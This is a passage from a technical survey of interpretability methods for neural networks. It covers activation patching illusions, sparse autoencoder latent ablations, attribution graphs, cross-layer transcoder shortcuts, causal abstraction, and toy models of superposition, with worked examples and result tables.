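Copying the value along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises that value from $1/\sqrt{2}$ to $5/\sqrt{2}$, which adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. The neurons change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. This makes $v$ appear to carry the input to the output, yet the third neuron still has the value 1. The output changed because the edit used the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally silent. Copying the value of either neuron alone would not have changed the output.

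Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and identifying who receives an object in a sentence. For the second task, they also described a direction they considered genuine, which they found using earlier work on the model's circuits. They did not conclude that patching is useless.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition may reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. If the reply is right, splitting a direction into an ignored part and a dormant part can give reason to suspect an illusion but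 can't establish whether there is one.

The risk is probably greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because the search selects for effect size regardless of how the direction changes the output. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations is less likely to learn a direction like $v$, since the second neuron never varies.

### How much does removing one latent matter?

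The simplest latents to test are those tied to a single token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model needs them. They picked latents whose direction $d$ aligned much better with one token's starting vector than with any other token's. In 4,096 passages of web text, they subtracted $z\,d$ wherever the latent was active and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other latents from the same dictionary with similar average activity.

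Across seven pairings of a model with a family of dictionaries, ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers. But in six of the seven pairings the median drop was less than 0.03, which reduces the token's odds by under 3%. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.37, which reduces the odds by about 31%. The controls' medians were all close to zero. Most of these latents therefore contribute to the logit, but calling them necessary would overstate such a small effect. The logit is also a narrow measure, because when a latent is active on the word itself, the logit reflects how strongly the model predicts the same word next, which may have little to do with how the model uses that word.

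The choice of controls mattered a lot. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single-token latent lowered the logit by 1.91 on average. Removing controls chosen to have directions as close as possible to the token's starting vector lowered it by 1.32. Most of the effect in that layer was therefore not specific to single-token latents, although these controls were still much less aligned with the token than the latents under test.

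Cho and colleagues also tried to measure redundancy. They converted the edited layer's activations directly into token scores, and counted a latent as "recovered" if its token's average rank at most roughly doubled. About 98% of the latents for Llama 3.1 8B recovered, compared with 62–71% for Gemma 2 with dictionaries from the Gemma Scope collection. The team concluded that the Llama latents are locally redundant. That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. A latent also counts as recovered if removing it never changed those scores, as happened with nearly all the controls, and the Llama latents had the largest median effect on the final output.

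The comparison between dictionaries is more convincing. Two dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B each had a latent for the token "al", as in "et al." Removing one lowered the logit by 0.38, and removing the other lowered it by 2.72. The network was the same in both cases, so the size of the effect partly reflects how each dictionary divided up the activations.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found much larger effects. They start from the weights, without running any text. For each token $t$ they compute two scores, one from the latent's encoder vector $e$ and one from its decoder direction $d$. Leaving out a rescaling step, these are

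$$\text{read}_t = e \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{write}_t = d \cdot U_t ,$$

where $E_t$ is the token's starting vector and $U_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute its logit. A latent with a high read score for "Paris" tends to activate on that word, and one with a high write score for it makes the model more likely to output it.

A latent with coherent write scores need not have coherent read scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of latents whose write scores picked out a coherent group of tokens rose from almost none in the early layers to over 50% in the last. The share with coherent read scores was very high at first and negligible after the first third of the network. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for $E_t$ and $U_t$, both shares were high at the two ends of the network and lower in the middle.

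They tested the write scores by removing 100 latents with coherent scores in each layer they examined and measuring the effect on the logit of the token with the highest write score. They paired each latent with a control that was active at the same position and had a matching norm but lacked coherent scores. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median effect was 0.8–7.1 for coherent latents, depending on the layer and model, and 0.02–0.13 for controls.

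These effects are far larger than most that Cho and colleagues measured, even though both teams made the same edit. Liu and Deng tested each latent on the text that activated it most and chose the token that its direction most directly promotes, whereas Cho and colleagues averaged over ordinary text. Liu and Deng's result shows what a latent can do at its strongest, but not how much the model usually relies on it. Their edit also tests only the write side, since it changes the latent's activity after the encoder has computed it.

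### Effects that change with the context

Even a latent with a large effect may not have the same effect on every prompt. Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like latents, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The copying operation stays the same across prompts, but the word it should produce changes.

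The researchers studied one layer of Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE. To find pointer-like latents, they selected those active at the last token in at least 90% of the prompts that the model answered correctly. They then removed all the latents in each group at once. The results below are for the TopK SAE. Each control figure is an average over 20 groups of latents of the same size and similar activity.

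| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with controls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label assigned to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy was 100% before the edit. Editing the chosen groups lowered accuracy more than editing the control groups on every task and with every type of SAE, though the difference was small for copying with a ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell to 95.7% with the chosen group and 98.3% with the control group. These tests show that the groups affect accuracy, but not that each latent in them does.

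To see what single latents do, the team removed one at a time and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed in each context. They scaled each list of changes to length 1, giving vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ for $n$ contexts, and averaged the similarity between every pair:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

A value near 1 means that the latent pushes the output in nearly the same direction every time. Only three of 239 pointer-like cases met the criteria for a single shared direction, and most of the rest were diffuse or fitted none of the defined patterns. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, only 25 had a single direction. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents, depending on the SAE, showed some simpler pattern, usually a set of several directions.

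Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be interpretable and matter to the output without being a reliable way to steer it. The contrast between the two groups is less well supported, because the team selected the groups differently. A pointer-like latent had to be active on prompts with many different answers, and any useful latent that meets this requirement is likely to affect different tokens in different prompts.

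### A complete protocol, from neutrino detection

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) took most of these precautions in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their network, PolarBERT, processes simulated data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from passing particles. It summarises each event as a vector of 256 numbers, and a small output network (the head) uses that vector to estimate the particle's direction. The team fitted an SAE with 1,024 latents to these vectors. Replacing a vector with its reconstruction moved the estimated direction by 0.65 degrees on average, while replacing the vector with the average vector moved the estimate by 56 degrees. A large reconstruction error therefore could not explain the results that followed.

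They divided a million events into separate sets for fitting the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate latents, confirming them and intervening on them. They also fixed the thresholds for each test in advance. A proposed interpretation then had to pass three steps:

1. Association. The latent's activity has to separate events with the property from events without it. The team measured this as the chance that the latent is more active on a random event with the property than on one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. A main candidate needed at least 0.75, and the team then tested it on new events.
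2. Selectivity. The latent has to pass again after the team matches the two groups on properties that might explain the association, including the number of light pulses, the total light and the true direction.
3. Causal relevance. The team removes the latent, writes in values from the opposite kind of event, or rescales its activity. To count as causal for a particular head, the effect has to exceed a minimum size, be at least two standard deviations above the average for matched controls, and be specific to the property or in the expected direction.

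The strongest candidate feature responded to bright events with few of the pulses most prone to noise. Its association score was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. But removing it increased the error in the estimated direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. Replacing its value with one from another kind of event had no effect.

The team then trained a second head on the same summary vectors to predict how large the direction error would be. It outputs the logarithm of one plus the error in degrees. They repeated the edits with this head:

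| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| The bright, clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| A latent for noise-prone pulses | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 194 latents associated with clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 latents associated with noise-prone pulses | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A change of +0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.36. The increase makes sense because the error head should predict a larger error without the sign of a bright, clean event. In all four SAEs trained from different seeds, the bright, clean latent had a clear effect on the error head and no meaningful effect on the direction head. The result for the single noise latent was less stable and passed in only one of the three SAEs that had such a latent.

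The positive result on the error head shows that the edit removes information a head can use, which makes the negative result on the direction head more credible. But the negative result shows only that the direction head does not depend on these latents. Information about how clean an event is could remain elsewhere in the 256 numbers.

Another latent shows why selectivity has to be tested before causal relevance. Its average activity rose with the total light, but it failed the selectivity test. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones, which could have been mistaken for proof that the head uses brightness. But raising its activity also increased the error, which was lowest at the latent's natural value. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the latent supports a normal summary vector, and that the head does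 not treat higher latent activity as greater brightness.

### What a positive or negative result permits one to say

Suppose that removing a latent described as "mentions of Paris" lowers the logit for "France" by much more than removing its controls does. This shows that the output depends on the latent's contribution in the kind of text tested. If switching the latent on in other text raises the logit, the latent is also enough to produce the effect there, given everything else the network has computed. Neither result shows that the latent is the network's representation of Paris. It might be a mixture of features, and even dictionaries with partly random directions can do well on tests of causal editing. Supporting the description requires separate evidence, such as a larger effect on facts about Paris than on facts about Lyon.

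If removing the latent changes nothing, the researcher can conclude that its contribution was not necessary for this output on these inputs, to within the smallest effect the test could have detected. The network may still use information about Paris, and even this latent may affect another output or have a backup that compensates for its removal. The negative result is stronger if the same edit clearly changes some other output, if writing in the latent's value also has no effect, and if the result holds for dictionaries trained from other seeds. When a backup seems likely, the researcher has to remove the suspected components together, which means testing a claim about a circuit.

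## Testing circuits built from features

A circuit consists of several components and the connections between them, so researchers can test it as a whole. They keep the circuit's components, ablate the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour persists. They also ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which can reveal backup components that the circuit leaves out.

### Faithfulness and completeness scores

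Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express the results as two ratios. Let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as a logit, averaged over the test inputs. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the intact network, $m(C)$ for its value after ablating everything outside the circuit, $m(\bar{C})$ for its value after ablating the circuit itself, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value after ablating both. Then

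$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Confusingly, its completeness is 0, because the rest of the network should not be able to produce the behaviour without it.

Take the network that stores "mentions Paris" twice, in $h_1$ and $h_2$, and add a unit $k$ that is active at 1 on every text. The logit for "France" is

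$$m = 4\max(h_1, h_2) + 2k .$$

On texts that mention Paris, all three units are 1 and the logit is 6. Suppose a quarter of a larger collection mentions Paris, so that $h_1$ and $h_2$ average 0.25 and $k$ averages 1. Setting all three units to zero gives $m(\varnothing) = 0$, while setting them to their averages gives $m(\varnothing) = 3$. These are the scores on the Paris texts:

| Circuit | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Completeness, zero ablation | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Completeness, mean ablation |
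|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1, h_2$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1, h_2, k$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$, faithfulness is $(4 - 0)/(6 - 0) = 0.67$ with zero ablation and $(6 - 3)/(6 - 3) = 1$ with mean ablation. The zero-ablation score is lower because the circuit has to account for the whole logit of 6, including the part that comes from $k$. With mean ablation, it only has to account for what makes "France" more likely here than in an average text, and $k$ doesn't contribute to that difference. The mean-ablation score also depends on the collection of texts used to compute the means. If every text in it mentioned Paris, mean ablation would change nothing and faithfulness would be 0/0.

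Both methods can create states that never occur in the network, since $k$ is never 0 and $h_1$ is never 0.25. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that earlier work found faithfulness scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. The scores can also hide errors on individual inputs. If the network gives 6 on every input, a circuit that gives 8 on half of them and 4 on the other half still has a faithfulness of 1.

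### Building an attribution graph

Computing these scores requires a candidate circuit. Finding one with SAEs is awkward because the neurons between one layer's latents and the next layer's respond nonlinearly. Replacing the MLP that contains those neurons with a transcoder makes it easier to calculate one latent's effect on another.

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, they build what they call an attribution graph:

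1. Run the model and record the active latents. Substitute the CLT for the MLPs, and add error terms that make up for whatever the CLT gets wrong on this prompt.
2. Freeze the remaining nonlinear steps at their recorded values. These are the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the residual stream.
3. For each active latent $s$ and later latent $t$, compute the edge $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the input of $t$. The edges into $t$, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its input.
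4. Prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

A latent can matter through intermediate latents as well as directly. To measure this, the team takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescales them to sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots .$$

If a latent supplies 40% of the input to a second latent, and the second supplies 50% of the input to a token's logit, the first contributes $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, or 20%, of the logit's input through that path. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten.

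One prompt gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the pruned graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the output.

The substituted network's output exactly matches the model's on the prompt only because the error terms correct any difference, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Without the error terms or the freezing, the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as that model about half the time, on a test that excluded the tokens easiest for the model to predict.

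### Comparing predicted effects with actual ones

An attribution graph predicts that suppressing a latent will weaken the later latents it supports. The team tests this by perturbing latents in the original model, usually by setting a group of related latents to the negative of their normal activity. In the acronym example, suppressing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group weakened the latents that promote "DA", as predicted.

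The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into routes better than they support this explanation of the last digit.

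For pairs of latents more generally, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent on the later one. The team also made matching perturbations in the original and substituted models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, and were worse with larger dictionaries. The graphs therefore indicate reasonably well which latents matter nearby, but they are poor at predicting the size of effects many layers later.

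The checks on individual examples are less demanding than they look. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually perturb several latents together, check only the direction of the effects, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Their simplified diagrams show selected parts of a graph, and they did not measure whether those parts are enough to produce the behaviour.

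They also describe prompts on which the method fails. When a prompt has mentioned Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. The perturbation experiments can't show this either, because they also freeze the attention patterns. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when a behaviour depends on those latents being suppressed. For example, when the model recognises a name, it suppresses a set of latents for being unable to answer.

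### Transcoders that skip a step

The CLT itself can introduce a more basic error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows that a CLT can reproduce every MLP output while replacing a multi-step computation with several single-step ones.

The forum version of the paper describes a network built by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

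$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

If *a* and *b* differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers fitted a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. Four of its first-layer latents each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four others handled inputs where a pair matched. The CLT had become a lookup table, whereas a separate transcoder for each layer recovered the second step of the computation.

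The two accounts predict different results under intervention. Setting $e$ and $f$ to zero in the network turns $i$ off. In the CLT, the final answer depends directly on the first-layer latents, so changing the intermediate values should not affect it.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because using an already active latent to write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a second latent. Under an ordinary sparsity penalty, the reduction is the same as for the merged latent for reviews of Paris restaurants: with decoder vectors of length 1, one latent that writes to two layers adds $\sqrt{2}$ to the penalty, while two separate latents add 2. For $n$ layers, these values become $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$. If the penalty counts only active latents, the extra decoder vectors add nothing to it.

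Some evidence suggests that this also happens in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Single-layer transcoders, trained jointly to keep the comparison fair, showed no such imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

The two methods also produced different graphs of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. In the graph from the layer-by-layer transcoders, general latents for lists of present-tense verbs helped to predict "sell". These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no similar latents in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept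 that the CLT's graph could be correct and the extra structure an artefact of the layer-by-layer transcoders.

A commenter on the post suggested testing the replacements on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers would prefer to fix the problem by penalising each layer's decoder separately, which would remove the $\sqrt{n}$ discount. They had not tried this, but another commenter had briefly tried it on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how activity was spread over the layers.

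Ameisen and colleagues had seen a related problem. When a prompt asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen, layer-by-layer transcoders gave a long chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduced to latents in one early layer. This simplification is useful if each layer only strengthens the same feature. However, the chain also included a Denmark latent that strengthened the Copenhagen latents and was strengthened by them, and the CLT graph did not show this interaction.

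### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers could avoid fitting errors by building circuits from the network's own neurons, but they have generally assumed that such circuits would be too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues argue that the circuits looked large partly because earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the second table of weights has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

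The team tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and $m$ is the difference between the two logits. They used gradients to score each neuron's contribution, kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. With a better way of computing the gradients, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to circuits of SAE latents.

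This is good evidence that a circuit can be small without a fitted dictionary. It doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron with several unrelated roles can still be important for grammar. The 200 neurons also don't fully explain the behaviour, because attention kept running normally and the connections need explaining too. When the team pruned connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 to pass 80% faithfulness.

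Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on the team's own measures. But they selected neurons by activity, while Arora and colleagues selected them by their effect on the output. The studies also measured different things, including how easy the units are to describe, so their results don't directly conflict.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. The team chose both the neurons and the size of each edit, so their test on 50 similar questions is stronger evidence. Rescaling a single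 "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

### Connections without a function

All these circuits describe one prompt or one narrow task. A more general account would read the connections from the weights, so that it held for every input. The direct connection from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is the dot product

$$V_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t ,$$

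where $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. This number is called a virtual weight, because it comes from multiplying the vectors and is not stored as a weight of its own.

Superposition makes virtual weights misleading. If three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, a latent that writes feature A has a virtual weight of −0.5 to a latent that reads feature B, even if the connection isn't useful to the network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts that pass through the limited dimensions of the residual stream and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

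They studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. After fitting a transcoder to its MLP, they wrote out about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output logits, and measured two properties of them. Effectiveness is how much a virtual weight changes the output probabilities, estimated as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

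where $a$ lists its contributions to the logits and the variance weights each token by its output probability $p$. Raising the logit of a token that remains very improbable therefore counts for little. Helpfulness is the rise in prediction loss after removing the virtual weight, and a negative value means that the weight does harm.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it has little effect because other contributions to the logits far outweigh it. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts sensible continuations near the top, such as "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

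The largest virtual weights for a latent that responds to Chinese text were helpful and easy to interpret, so large weights aren't always interference. Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But there were still too many helpful weights to read. In a random sample, 48% had a positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, more than the number of weights in the original transformer. They suspect that choosing better units would help more than ranking connections better. These proportions may not hold for larger models, and this model's loss was still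 falling when training stopped.

Attribution graphs avoid much of the interference because they include only latents that are active on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried ranking virtual weights by how often and how strongly two latents are active together. This revealed more interpretable connections, but it handles inhibition badly, since two latents are rarely active together if one reliably suppresses the other.

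### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm they think the network implements and look for its steps in the activations. The algorithm counts as a match, or a causal abstraction of the network, if there is a mapping between their states under which corresponding interventions give corresponding results.

For the Boolean network, the algorithm might compute *u* = (*a* XOR *b*) and *v* = (*c* XOR *d*), then output *u* AND *v*. If *u* and *v* are both true on one input, replacing *u* with its value from a second input where it is false changes the algorithm's output from true to false. In the network, copying $e$ and $f$ from the second input to the first changes $i$ from 1 to 0, so the network and the algorithm agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which they agree.

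A step of an algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons in a trained network. Researchers therefore fit an invertible function $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the coordinates of $\phi(x)$ and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. Most studies require $\phi$ to be linear, though the definition also allows nonlinear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has, for every possible output, an activation vector that leads to it.

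These assumptions make the result less surprising. If every input produces a distinct activation vector, a complicated enough $\phi$ can identify the input and write the algorithm's intermediate values into chosen coordinates. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation vector that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the mapping can produce the match in this way, the match is almost no evidence of how the network computes its answer.

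The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. The team used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear $\phi$, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights. On a different task, however, one of three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a nonlinear $\phi$. The team attributes this to a $\phi$ that was too small.

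One safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem does not cover. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, the accuracy of a linear $\phi$ rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. But linear maps would miss any information the network stores nonlinearly. They also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Another safeguard is to test $\phi$ on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear map failed. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such tests, and describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Another useful control would be to apply the same procedure to a random network.

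Restricting $\phi$ may still leave more than one answer. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others showing that many algorithms can match the same network. The same ambiguity affects circuits. In the Paris example, $h_1$ alone and $h_2$ alone each have perfect faithfulness under mean ablation.

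## Why training produces features: results from small models

Several dictionaries or algorithms can fit the same trained network, so it would help to know in advance what kind of features training should produce. Nobody has a theory that predicts this for large language models. The existing results come from networks small enough to solve on paper or to train thousands of times, using data whose features the researchers chose.

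### Dropping a feature or sharing a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover them. For a list of values $x$, the network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. The vector $b$ adds a constant to each output. Each feature is zero on a share $S$ of inputs, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

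$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ is a weight that the researchers set. It stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

With two features and one dimension, we can work out the best arrangement by hand. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with $W = (1, 0)$, or store both in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$. If only one feature is active, the second arrangement recovers it perfectly, because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative reading to zero. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two feature values.

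Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active. Dropping the second feature gives an average loss of $I_2(p/3 - p^2/4)$, if $b$ supplies that feature's average value. Sharing the dimension, with $b$ at zero, gives $(I_1 + I_2)\,p^2/6$. The loss from sharing depends on $p^2$ because it arises only when both features are active. Here are the values for $I_1 = 1$ and $I_2 = 0.5$:

| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if the second is dropped | Loss if they share |
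|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.0017 | 0.000025 |

Sharing is better when $p$ is below about 44%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 16%. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is also 16%, and above it dropping the first feature is best.

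Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes: the network did not represent the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in it. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because, although the loss of each arrangement changes smoothly, the best arrangement switches where two of the losses cross.

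Larger networks behaved similarly. A network with five dimensions and 20 features of decreasing importance kept only the five most important features when all 20 were always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in superposition. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when features were very rare.

None of this happens without the ReLU. Suppose that only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. The loss is then

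$$I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2 .$$

The left-hand term falls as the network represents feature $i$ better. The sum measures interference, or false readings of the other features. A negative overlap $W_j \cdot W_i$ adds nothing to it, and a slightly negative $b_j$ can cancel a small positive overlap. In a network without the ReLU, positive and negative overlaps both add to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers it.

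### Dimensions per feature

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. For three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1^2 + (-0.5)^2 + (-0.5)^2 = 1.5$. Each feature therefore gets 2/3 of a dimension, and the three together use exactly the two dimensions available. Other regular arrangements give other fractions:

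| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

When the team gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the measured values clustered at fractions like these, and opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsities. The team suspects that such neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model. Unequal features distort the geometry. For example, when five features formed a pentagon and each was active on 5% of inputs, making one feature rarer pulled the others towards it. When that feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed to two opposite pairs, which left out the rare feature.

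Correlations between features probably matter more for interpretability. The toy network tends to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together, and opposite directions for features that never do. If two features always occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores their combination, $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, and loses the difference between them. Here the network itself merges the features, whereas the merged latent for reviews of Paris restaurants was a fault of the dictionary. A dictionary with one latent for the pair would describe this network correctly, even though the data contains two features.

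### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also tracked the dimensionality of each feature during training, in a network that ended up storing all its features in opposite pairs. Each feature stayed at one level for a while and then jumped to another, rather than drifting smoothly towards its final value of 1/2. Features sometimes swapped places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments as the jumps, very slightly at one and more clearly at a later one.

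Another network represented two groups of three correlated features in three dimensions. Its training passed through distinct stages that were visible in the loss. The network first learned roughly the solution that principal component analysis would give. Its feature directions then rearranged themselves, often ending as an octahedron in which each feature pointed opposite one from the other group. Some runs developed differently partway through, presumably depending on which arrangement their directions were closest to at that point.

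The team suspects that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these. Enough small jumps at different times would add up to a smooth curve, but gradual learning could produce one just as well. Distinguishing the two explanations requires following individual features in a large model.
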